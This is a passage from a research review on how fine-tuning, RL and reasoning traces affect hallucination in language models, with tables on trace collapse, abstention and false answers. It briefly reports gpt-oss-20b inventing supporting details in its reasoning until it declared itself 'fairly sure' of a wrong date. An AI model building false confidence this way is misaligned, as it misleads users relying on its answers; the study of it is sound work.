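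Memorisation was strongest on the hardest questions, and GRPO can also explain this. With rewards of 1 and 0, a correct response gets an advantage of about 2.6 if it is the only one out of eight, but about 0.4 if seven are correct. GRPO therefore reinforces a false statement much more strongly when it appears in a rare correct response.

The effect is small for any one statement. On TriviaQA, the models picked the false statement about 40% of the time before training on it and about 44% after, compared with 25% for random guessing. In most cases, all four options were false, so picking the invented one does not show that the model would state it unprompted. In a sample of 200 questions, 39 happened to include the true answer. On those, the model chose the truth 27 times before training and 15 times after, while it chose the invented statement 8 times before and 14 after. When Atmakuru and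 Goyal replaced one option with "None of the above", the models chose that option 7.23 points less often after training on the false statement. This suggests that they became more likely to accept a false claim, although rejecting three options is not the same as admitting ignorance.

Accuracy on new questions still rose over two passes, by an average of 3.2 points on TriviaQA and 8.9 points on QuALITY. RL can therefore improve a model's answers overall while making some false statements more likely.

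### How many claims each format contains

Checking only the final answer verifies a bare answer, which makes a single claim, but misses false statements in a trace. Atmakuru and Goyal had a judge model label every sentence in 200 traces from each model, all with correct final answers. Dividing each model's total number of false sentences by 200 gives its average per trace.

| Training target | Sentences per trace | False sentences per trace |
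|---|---|---|
| Bare answer to a TriviaQA question | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B trace, TriviaQA | 11.4 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-14B trace, TriviaQA | 13.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-4B trace, QuALITY | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If traces for 8,000 questions contained false sentences at the same rate as Qwen3-4B's traces on TriviaQA, they would contain about 38,000 of them, while correct bare answers to the same questions would contain none. Qwen3-4B's traces were fairly short because responses were limited to 1,024 tokens during training. Longer traces could each contain dozens of unverified claims.

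This difference in numbers does not lead directly to a difference in harm. Direct answers can also contain many claims, and the responses in Becker and colleagues' experiment on known claims averaged 13 to 17 each without a reasoning trace. The number of unverified claims therefore depends on the length and subject of the whole target, not just on whether it includes a trace. Mathematics traces contain few claims about the world, which may be why Ren and colleagues found no loss of truthfulness after training on them for eight epochs.

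The source of the trace also matters. A model already assigns fairly high probability to its own false statements, so training on each one may change it only a little. A stronger teacher makes fewer errors, but its traces may contain many true facts unfamiliar to the student, and training on such facts caused forgetting in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. SFT also averages the loss over every token, so each claim in a long trace may carry less weight than a bare answer would.

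Kaplan and colleagues' explanation suggests that rejected guesses in traces pose a particular risk. A false guess is often about the same person or place as the question, so its key would overlap almost completely with that of the true fact. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closest to a side-by-side comparison of fine-tuning with and without reasoning traces, in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them, which made those facts known, and left the other 1,000 people unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on facts presented either as bare answers or within short step-by-step answers. For example, a bare answer might say that someone studied dentistry, while a step-by-step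 answer would add that dentistry belongs to medicine and conclude "Medicine".

Training on unknown facts lowered accuracy with both bare answers and step-by-step reasoning. When Dang and colleagues replaced one of the four kinds of fact in the bare answers with facts about unknown people, accuracy on the same kind of question about known people fell by more than half. Unfamiliar facts in written reasoning can also damage direct recall. When the team instead replaced the facts in one of 12 step-by-step tasks, accuracy fell most on that task, but it fell more on direct questions, including ones about real people and places, than on the other step-by-step tasks.

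Similar wording seems to spread the damage. On variants of a step-by-step task, accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points when the wording was similar and by 6 to 7 points when it was different. Whether the meaning stayed the same made little difference. For bare answers, Dang and colleagues also found that ending the training with known facts (20% of the data) brought accuracy close to that of a model trained only on known facts.

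The experiment by Dang and colleagues does not show whether bare answers or step-by-step answers do more harm. They replaced one of four tasks in the bare-answer data but one of 16 in the step-by-step data, which also included bare answers about known people. Their step-by-step answers were also short and accurate, without the false starts that Atmakuru and Goyal found in longer traces. No published study appears to have taught the same unknown facts to two copies of one model, one in each format, while keeping the other training data the same, and then counted their false answers.

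## Reasoning models fine-tuned on answers alone

Companies often adapt a reasoning model to their own work using data that contains no reasoning. A bank, for example, may have thousands of customer messages labeled by category, but no record of how staff chose the categories. Fine-tuning on such data can stop the model from writing reasoning traces, sometimes within a single pass through the data. Neither Huan and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues could have observed this, because they started from a base model that had not been trained to write traces. Nobody seems to have measured whether a reasoning model also hallucinates more once it stops writing traces.

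### How the traces disappear

In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) sort responses into four classes. A valid trace is complete, contains some text and can be reliably separated from the answer. An empty trace has tags with nothing between them, a missing trace leaves no reasoning to extract, and a truncated trace starts but never properly ends. Reasoning-trace collapse is the progressive loss of valid traces during fine-tuning. The classes describe only form, so a valid trace may still contain false statements.

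The researchers fine-tuned four open-weight reasoning models on 2,674 chemistry questions. Each target response explains the answer and then states it, but has no separate reasoning trace. Every 100 updates, they tested the models on 256 questions from each of chemistry, GSM8K (school mathematics) and EvalPlus (programming). The table compares the models before training and after three passes through the data. The results are for each model's default training format, averaged over two runs.

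| Model | Chemistry: accuracy (%) | Chemistry: valid traces (%) | GSM8K: accuracy (%) | GSM8K: valid traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9 → 54.1 | 73.0 → 0.0 | 95.3 → 79.5 | 98.4 → 60.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 23.8 → 19.9 | 83.6 → 59.2 | 96.5 → 41.4 | 99.6 → 44.9 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 32.4 → 54.5 | 57.4 → 0.2 | 85.9 → 69.9 | 93.8 → 58.6 |
| Nemotron-7B | 34.0 → 53.5 | 73.0 → 0.0 | 94.5 → 92.4 | 100.0 → 99.4 |

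In chemistry, only about 10% of Qwen3-8B's responses still had a valid reasoning trace after 400 updates, and none did after 700. Each update used four examples, so the first pass through the data ended at about update 669.

Li and Debnath (2026), of the cloud-computing company Crusoe, ran similar experiments on three other models and explain in *Preserving the trace* why this happens so fast. When an example has no reasoning, the software that formats training data for Qwen3-4B-Thinking inserts an empty trace before the answer. If the answer is a short category label, three of the target's nine tokens belong to the empty trace. Every example therefore trains the model to close its trace immediately. Other models' software leaves the trace out, and those models learn to start with the answer.

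Neither an empty reasoning trace nor omitting the reasoning tags is reliably safer. When Twist and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with an empty trace, its default format, 60.2% of its GSM8K traces were valid, compared with 96.3% when they omitted the tags. The R1-distilled Llama showed the opposite pattern. Without tags, its default, 58.6% of its traces were valid, compared with 100% with an empty trace. Lower learning rates delayed the collapse but also weakened learning of the new task.

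### Accuracy overall and accuracy with a valid trace

Qwen3-8B's chemistry accuracy nearly doubled during fine-tuning as its reasoning traces disappeared, so a developer who checked only that score would consider the training a success. Some of the gain came from the model finishing its responses. Before fine-tuning, 27% of its chemistry responses had truncated traces, and none of those counted as correct.

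On GSM8K, accuracy did fall, but the overall score doesn't show why. Twist and colleagues therefore also report accuracy among responses with a valid trace. If $v$ is the share of responses with a valid trace, then overall accuracy is

$$A = v\,A_{\text{valid}} + (1-v)\,A_{\text{invalid}}$$

After fine-tuning, 60.2% of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K responses had a valid trace, and 98.4% of those were correct. Responses with a valid trace therefore account for $0.602 \times 98.4 \approx 59.2$ points of the overall 79.5% accuracy. The other 39.8% of responses account for the remaining 20.3 points, so about 51% of them were correct. The model was still very accurate when it produced a valid trace, but it did so less often than before fine-tuning.

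Of all responses, 21.7% were invalid because their traces were empty and 18.2% because their traces were truncated. If truncated responses again scored zero, all 20.3 points came from the responses with empty traces, so about 93% of those were correct. Most of the loss on GSM8K would then come from truncated traces, and very little from skipping the reasoning. However, the model may have skipped reasoning mainly on easy questions, so the 93% doesn't show that reasoning was unnecessary in general.

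The same caution applies to the 98.4%, because the questions on which the model still reasoned may have been easier than the rest. These questions stayed largely the same over time, though. Of the 152 that one run answered correctly with a valid trace at the end, about 147 had also been answered that way 400 updates earlier. The remaining traces also showed no clear drop in quality, as GPT-5-mini judged 94 of 100 valid traces correct before fine-tuning and 92 of 100 afterwards.

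A model can keep writing reasoning traces after fine-tuning and still lose accuracy. With an empty trace in its training data, the R1-distilled Llama wrote a valid trace for every GSM8K question, but its accuracy was 70.1%, almost the same as the 69.9% it reached when many traces were missing.

### Leaving the empty trace out of the loss

Loss masking removes the training signal that teaches a model to write an empty trace. The developer first formats each example with an empty trace before the answer. The model computes a probability for every token as usual, but each token's term in the loss now has a weight $m_t$:

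$$L = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

The weight is 0 for the tokens of the empty trace and 1 for the tokens of the answer. In the nine-token example, the loss is the average over only the six answer tokens. The model still has the empty trace as input when it predicts the answer, but it is no longer trained to produce one.

Twist and colleagues tested two versions. "Masked-think" leaves only the empty trace out of the loss, so the question's tokens still count. "Response-only" leaves out the question too. They compared both with distillation, for which they gave GPT-5-mini each question with its correct answer and had it write a short summary of the reasoning that leads to that answer. This produced traces for 2,408 of the 2,674 examples. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the share of valid traces.

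| Model and test | Default (%) | Masked-think (%) | Response-only (%) | Teacher traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 54.1 / 0.0 | 42.8 / 81.4 | 45.1 / 83.0 | 50.8 / 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 79.5 / 60.2 | 96.5 / 99.8 | 96.5 / 99.6 | 96.7 / 99.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 19.9 / 59.2 | 20.7 / 61.9 | 31.8 / 71.3 | 10.9 / 23.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 41.4 / 44.9 | 64.8 / 69.3 | 49.8 / 52.5 | 21.1 / 21.9 |
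| R1-distilled Llama-8B, chemistry | 54.5 / 0.2 | 41.8 / 61.7 | 38.9 / 53.7 | 55.3 / 98.2 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B, GSM8K | 69.9 / 58.6 | 71.7 / 100.0 | 77.5 / 99.0 | 68.4 / 100.0 |
| Nemotron-7B, chemistry | 53.5 / 0.0 | 44.3 / 75.4 | 50.0 / 82.0 | 44.7 / 97.9 |
| Nemotron-7B, GSM8K | 92.4 / 99.4 | 94.7 / 100.0 | 92.6 / 100.0 | 92.8 / 100.0 |

Masking kept most of the traces in three of the four models, usually with some loss of chemistry accuracy. Teacher traces preserved the format better in those three models but damaged Olmo-3-7B the most. Most of Olmo's truncated GSM8K responses ended well before the length limit, so raising the limit would not have helped.

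Li and Debnath found masking much less effective. They trained models on 900 GSM8K questions with the answers alone, then tested them on other GSM8K questions. They also tried a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model's next-token probabilities, much like the one Kaplan and colleagues used to reduce forgetting. Each table cell again gives accuracy, then valid traces.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Thinking (%) | Gemma-4-31B (%) | gpt-oss-20b (%) |
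|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 96.5 / 100 | 90.5 / 99 | 90.5 / 100 |
| Answers alone | 34.5 / 0 | 67.0 / 0 | 31.7 / 0 |
| Masking | 32.8 / 0 | – | – |
| Masking and KL penalty | 96.0 / 99 | 66.5 / 30 | 95.5 / 100 |
| Teacher traces | 94.5 / 100 | 97.2 / 100 | 93.5 / 99 |

Masking alone did not help Qwen here, although it had worked well for Qwen3-8B. Li and Debnath used a learning rate ten times higher, and their targets did not explain the answer. The chemistry experiment's targets did, so those models could still work through a problem after losing the separate trace. Gemma's formatting inserts no empty trace to mask, so its result reflects the KL penalty alone.

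A high share of valid traces can also be misleading. On Banking77, a set of customer messages sorted into 77 categories, 99.4% of Qwen's responses had valid traces with masking alone. Nearly all of these traces only stated the category that Qwen then gave as its answer. Twist and colleagues did not check for this repetition.

Omitting the reasoning trace does no harm on some tasks. Qwen reached 93.3% accuracy on Banking77 after training on answers alone, compared with 83.3% after training on teacher traces. When the test also included categories missing from the training data, training on teacher traces gave higher accuracy, 74.2% compared with 68.7% for answers alone. In an earlier round of experiments, Li and Debnath made a teacher-trained Qwen model answer without its trace. Its accuracy fell by 46 points on competition mathematics but by one point on Banking77.

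*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the model as its own teacher, with no need for masking or a stronger model. One copy of the model, the student, is given only the question and writes a response. Another copy, the teacher, is also given the example answer, and training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the teacher still reasons in the model's usual style, training does not push the student to stop reasoning.

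Ordinary SFT on about 20,000 medical examples without traces lowered Olmo-3-7B-Think's accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Self-distillation on the same examples raised accuracy to 43.7%, with responses averaging 4,180 tokens.

### Suppressed or erased reasoning

A model that has stopped writing traces may still be able to reason. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) tests this by starting each response with the tag that opens a trace, so that the model always reasons first. Sheikh trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, then trained the same LoRA parameters for 20 more updates on programming puzzles with answers but no traces.

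A copy trained on 4,480 solutions once each scored 94.6% on mathematics before the puzzle training and 94.8% after. A copy trained on 579 solutions about eight times each fell from 95.4% to 22.5%. Even then, the ability was mostly suppressed rather than erased, since five updates of further training on reasoning restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

The first result depends on the method of later training. When Sheikh merged the LoRA parameters into the model and trained a new set on the puzzles, the copy trained once on each solution scored 13.3%, down from 95.0%. Starting the trace for a model is therefore a useful test, but a low score does not prove that the model has lost the ability.

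### The HealthBench Hard result

The largest drop after fine-tuning without a chain of thought comes from Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on reference answers from HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, and tested it on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of 1,000. The training answers covered most of the other 4,000 conversations. The model's score fell from 0.1988 to 0.0004.

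The model was tested with thinking off both before and after fine-tuning, so a loss of traces did not cause the fall. With thinking on, the starting model scored 0.250 from the same grader, Kimi-K2-Instruct, so switching thinking off lowered its score by only about 0.05. The experiment did not include a version fine-tuned on answers with reasoning, so it can't show whether including a chain of thought would have prevented the drop.

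The score is not a measure of truthfulness either. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, worth between −10 and 10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the official scoring rule:

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij} z_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(w_{ij}, 0)}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the point value of criterion $j$ in conversation $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. If a conversation has criteria worth 10, 5 and −8 points, a response that meets only the second and third gets a score of $(5-8)/(10+5) = -0.2$. The benchmark averages these scores over all conversations and sets a negative average to zero, so 0.0004 is almost the lowest possible result.

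A response can lose points by leaving out necessary advice without saying anything false. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports that another model, Kimi-K2.6, failed mostly through such omissions rather than penalties. Length also affects the score, and *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) corrects for it by subtracting about 0.08 from a HealthBench Hard score for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. The average alone doesn't show whether the fine-tuned Qwen3-32B wrote short, incomplete answers or whether penalties for harmful or false advice cancelled the points it earned.

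Overfitting is another possible cause. Ye and colleagues found that the loss on held-out examples rose rapidly after the first pass through the data. They report testing the version with the lowest held-out loss "after 200 steps", but three passes through 4,000 examples in batches of 64 take only about 188 steps, so it is unclear how long that version had trained.

### Factual reliability after collapse

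No published study appears to have counted a reasoning model's false answers and abstentions before and after its traces collapsed. Twist and colleagues measured accuracy in chemistry, mathematics and programming, and Li and Debnath measured it in mathematics and text classification. The medical test of Olmo-3-7B-Think comes closer to measuring factual knowledge, but its grader marked responses only as correct or incorrect. The drop of almost eight points could therefore include refusals and unfinished answers as well as false ones.

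Shenfeld and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, on TruthfulQA. Its score fell from 47.9 to 36.8 after SFT on chemistry, 37.5 after SFT on tool use and 39.8 after SFT on medicine. With self-distillation, it stayed between 46.5 and 47.3. SFT can thus lower the truthfulness score of a model that had no reasoning traces before training. If a reasoning model's score fell similarly, the missing traces might not be the reason.

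Losing the trace could increase or reduce hallucination. A model might recall fewer facts without it, but a user who reads the whole response would see fewer unsupported claims, such as the false sentences that Atmakuru and Goyal found in traces with correct final answers. Truncated responses, like many of those on GSM8K, lower accuracy without adding a false answer.

Researchers could separate these effects by giving SimpleQA to a reasoning model before and after answer-only fine-tuning, testing each version with and without a reasoning trace. If the fine-tuned model gave more false answers than the original in both formats, the missing trace would not account for all of the damage.

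## Thinking switched on and off in the same model

Many models can answer a question with or without a chain of thought. Comparing the two answers isolates the effect of thinking, because the model's parameters, and therefore everything it learned in training, stay the same.

In most of these comparisons, thinking raised accuracy on factual questions. Its effect on false answers varied more, mainly because it also changed how often models declined to answer. In tool use, thinking made Qwen3 models hallucinate more about missing tools on one benchmark but make fewer unnecessary tool calls on two others.

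### Recalling a single fact

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether thinking helps models answer questions that need no multi-step reasoning, such as who wrote a certain book. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B without a search tool, both with thinking on and with it off. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asks for authors, spouses, record labels and manufacturers.

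They sampled 100 answers per question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Thinking raised it for all three models on both sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Their summary measure is a weighted average of the relative gains. If $a_k$ is the value of pass@k with thinking on and $b_k$ the value with thinking off, the measure is

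$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k\,(a_k/b_k - 1)}{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k}$$

A single attempt has a weight of 1 out of a total of 5,050, so the measure describes which answers a model can reach and barely reflects the accuracy a user gets by asking once. That accuracy also rose, but by less. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it went from 20.6% to about 28% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to about 57% on EntityQuestions.

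Multi-step questions did not benefit more from thinking than simple ones, although there were too few multi-step questions to rule out a difference. Gekhman and colleagues infer that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) supports this, finding that in models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts it had not stored.

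Reasoning models do not necessarily use this ability well. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four of them on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The models reasoned better with the instruction, which they do not need for mathematics or programming. RL on factual questions can teach them to recall more.

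### Extra computation and related facts

A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer trace gives it more computation before it answers. To test whether this alone helps, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. With this filler, single-attempt accuracy was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, so meaningless text produced most of the gain from thinking. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the benefit does not come just from being in thinking mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler raised accuracy up to about 2,000 tokens and then lowered it.

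Filler never matched real thinking over many attempts, so the content of the trace must also matter. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each trace, removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the same model with thinking off. The model did better with this short list of facts than with the same amount of filler, and it recovered most of the pass@k gain from thinking.

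For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking. Its trace listed the kings in order, and when the model received that list without the tenth king, it gave the right name. When it received filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. A stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer weakened the effect but did not eliminate it, so leaked answers can't explain the whole benefit.

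### False facts in the trace

The related facts that a model generates in its reasoning trace help only if they are true. Gekhman and colleagues checked each fact in Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces separately, using the same model with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces whose facts were all correct led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

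Much of this gap could come from question difficulty, since a model is more likely to get both the facts and the answer wrong on an obscure subject. The checker also counted a fact as false if it found no evidence for it, which is more likely for obscure subjects. To control for difficulty, Gekhman and colleagues compared the two kinds of trace within each question. They fitted a line that predicts accuracy after false facts from accuracy after true ones. If false facts made no difference, the slope should be 1, but it was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions.

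This evidence is weaker than it seems because some of the accuracies come from only ten traces, and random error in the predictor pulls a slope below 1 even when there is no effect. A direct test would insert false facts into otherwise identical traces, but nobody did this. It is still plausible that false facts mislead the model, given how much true ones help.

Keeping only traces whose facts were all correct would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. This filtering is of limited use when answering questions, because a system that can search the web to check a trace could also look up the answer. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding correct facts during training instead, as KnowRL does.

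### False answers and abstentions

Pass@k counts only correct answers. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) also counted false answers and abstentions in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. They tested six models from 2025 on 800 SimpleQA questions, with thinking off and on, and usually told the models to answer only when sure. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

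| Model (thinking off → on) | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Correct as a share of attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 | 45 → 74 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 | 15 → 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 | 30 → 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 | 38 → 36 |
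| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 | 5 → 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 | 8 → 9 |

Only GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini improved on every measure except abstention, where they moved in opposite directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's attempts were about as reliable with thinking on as before, but it attempted more questions and so gave many more false answers. Qwen3-8B had the largest fall in false answers, but it also gave slightly fewer correct ones, so most of its apparent improvement came from declining to answer more often. A study that reported only the hallucination rate would show Gemini getting much worse and Qwen3-8B much better, although neither result is strong evidence of what the model can recall.

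The settings also varied between models. Gemini's thinking was limited to 256 tokens, which often cut it short. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of questions when told to answer only if sure, so Zhao and colleagues left that instruction out for those two models. Claude's prompt also told it to use its whole thinking budget when thinking was on.

Thinking helped more on FRAMES, a set of questions that require combining several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. Accuracy rose for all six models, and GPT-5's went from 14.6% to 64.9%. GPT-5's false answers also rose, from 10.4% to 15.4%, because with thinking off it had declined to answer 75% of the questions.

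Thinking helps on some questions and hurts on others, so a developer can use the difference as a training signal, as mixed-mode advantage regularization does.

### Longer reasoning

Once thinking is on, making it longer does not consistently improve accuracy for most of the 14 models that Zhao and colleagues tested. On SimpleQA, false answers rose by about 9 percentage points for GPT-5, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, as their reasoning grew roughly tenfold. If accuracy stays the same while false answers increase, the model must be abstaining less. In gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new false answers were to questions that it had declined at low effort.

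In an R1-distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, by contrast, the rate of false answers fell by more than 12 points with longer reasoning. In 89% of the cases where a false answer disappeared, the model declined to answer rather than answering correctly.

To see why gpt-oss-20b attempted more questions, Zhao and colleagues read its traces. In one, the model gave "maybe in 2005" as the date a researcher received an honour, then generated made-up supporting details until the trace read "fairly sure". They compare this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes. They also report that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort, but 17% at high effort.

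That second finding does not show that the model settled on a wrong answer sooner. Its high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so 17% of a long trace is about three times as many tokens as 46% of a short one. The example is better evidence for the paper's explanation, but it is only one case.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why longer reasoning has limited value. Let $A$ be the correct answer to a question $c$, $\hat p$ the trained model, $T$ everything the model writes and $\hat R$ its final answer. Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Since the model writes its reasoning without any outside source,

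$$I(A;\hat R \mid c) \le I(A;T \mid c) \le I(A;\hat p \mid c)$$

The final answer cannot contain more information about the truth than the trained model does. If the question has $m$ equally likely answers, it follows that

$$P(\text{not correct}) \ge 1 - \frac{I(A;\hat p \mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}$$

For someone's birthday, $m$ is 365. If the model has no information about it, the formula gives a failure rate of at least 88%, however long the model thinks. (Pure guessing would fail more than 99% of the time, so the limit is a loose one.)

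This limit is consistent with the gains in recall, because a model may store information that it cannot use when it answers directly. The theory does not predict how often a model will decline to answer, so it cannot predict whether thinking will increase false answers. It does suggest longer reasoning should help more when the model can search for information. On a set of difficult research questions, giving GPT-5 mini more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when it had a search tool. Without the tool, accuracy did not change and false answers rose by more than 10 points.

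### Terms that do not exist

Results on PhantomBench, the benchmark of invented terms and names, seem to show that longer reasoning reduces false answers. Jung and Gonen asked gpt-oss-20b where invented terms came from or were used. The model gave false information in 72.7% of responses at low reasoning effort and 43.9% at medium effort.

However, these rates cover only finished responses. At medium effort, the model reached its token limit on three-quarters of these questions without answering. Had it finished every response, its false-answer rate across all questions could have been anywhere from 11%, if it declined all the unfinished ones, to 86%, if it answered them all. The upper figure is higher than the low-effort rate, so the comparison does not show which setting is safer.

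The evidence is firmer for questions about what an invented term means, because the model finished 80% of them at medium effort. Even if every unfinished response had been false, the rate of false answers would have been about 53%, slightly below the 55% at low effort. More reasoning therefore did not increase false answers on those questions. Jung and Gonen did not test the model with reasoning switched off.

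### Grids, chess positions and terminals

In other tests, the model has all the information in front of it. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as any false claim a model makes about a world whose exact state is known. The worlds are rooms drawn on a grid, chess positions and records of work in a computer terminal. Perceptual questions are about something the model can read directly, such as whether a room contains a key. Causal questions are about what would happen next, such as whether a gate would open if someone put an object on a pressure plate. An error on a causal question is often a mistake in reasoning rather than an invented fact.

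The table gives the share of wrong answers with thinking off and at a medium setting.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, perceptual | 3.7 → 1.7 | 2.8 → 1.1 | 0.3 → 0.4 |
| Grid, causal | 20.1 → 25.2 | 19.7 → 24.0 | 24.5 → 25.3 |
| Chess, all questions | 33.3 → 24.7 | 39.7 → 19.8 | 48.3 → 0.3 |
| Terminal, all questions | – | 20.8 → 17.8 | 13.6 → 5.9 |

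Thinking made the two Claude models worse only on the causal grid questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a model has to simulate events, more reasoning gives it more chances to invent plausible steps. Their results for individual levels fit this explanation poorly, because error rates should then have risen most on the hardest levels. Six of the nine causal levels are on their list of the hardest tests, and thinking slightly reduced the average error rate on those six, from 30.6% to 29.3% for Opus and from 30.1% to 27.9% for Sonnet. Unless the levels have very unequal numbers of questions, the overall increase must come from the three easier ones.

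The gains in chess and terminal work may overstate the value of thinking mode, because models with thinking off had little room to work through a position in their answers. They were limited to 256 tokens, while models with thinking on had about 16,000 more for reasoning.

Thinking also did not reliably help GPT-5.5 recognise when a terminal record lacked the information needed to answer a question. It answered 80.8% of these questions correctly with thinking off, 76.9% at medium effort and 84.3% at high effort. Liu and colleagues infer that reasoning interferes with abstention. There were about 105 such questions, so each thinking setting differs from thinking off by about four answers, which could easily be due to chance.

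### Chain-of-thought prompts

A model without a thinking mode can still reason if the prompt asks it to. Some of the most favourable evidence that this helps comes from medical questions. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), Kim, Jeong and colleagues found that chain of thought reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. That figure doesn't measure how large the reductions were.

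Results on TruthfulQA are less consistent. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, measured the share of answers that a judge model marked as both truthful and informative. Asking Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reason raised this share from 61.0% to 73.0% on 200 questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 75.5% with reasoning and 76.1% without, on an unknown number of questions.

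Another prompt raised the Llama model's score on all 817 questions to 80.2%, but that prompt told the model to consider common beliefs, which is what TruthfulQA tests. Having the model rewrite its answer without any critique worked as well as asking it to reason, so the 12-point gain may not depend on reasoning.

The choice of judge may also affect the result. Sun had the model critique and revise its answers. The original judge, Llama-3.3-70B, scored the revised answers 3.1 points higher than the first versions, while GPT-6 Astra scored them 3.9 points lower. The answers from the chain-of-thought test no longer exist, so nobody can check whether the chain-of-thought gain would also reverse under a different judge.

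Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, also found mixed effects on truth and informativeness in TruthfulQA. Their results on other questions let us roughly separate the effects of training and thinking, because they tested an ordinary assistant and a model trained on reasoning traces, each with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. PopQA asks about less well-known subjects. The table gives accuracy measured by text matching.

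| Model | TriviaQA: direct (%) | TriviaQA: reasoning (%) | PopQA: direct (%) | PopQA: reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.4 | 81.6 | 30.3 | 35.1 |
| R1-distilled Llama-8B | 61.8 | 63.2 | 16.1 | 22.1 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by one to six points in both models, but the distilled model was still 13 to 18 points behind in either format. By this measure, its lower accuracy comes from how the models were built, not from whether they reason when answering. The two models are not a matched pair, so training on traces may not be the cause.

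Scoring by similarity of meaning gives different results. The TriviaQA gap shrinks from 13 points without reasoning to 4 with it, and on PopQA the distilled model does better than the ordinary one without reasoning. But this scoring method seems less reliable than text matching. On HaluEval questions, it gives the ordinary model 77.4% with one reasoning prompt and 38.9% with another, while text matching gives almost the same score for both.

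### Detecting false answers

Even when reasoning makes false answers less common, it can make the remaining ones harder to detect. Many detectors look for signs of uncertainty, such as a low probability for the words of the answer. A chain of thought can hide that uncertainty. If $r$ is a reasoning trace, the overall probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is an average over all the traces the model might write:

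$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, r)$$

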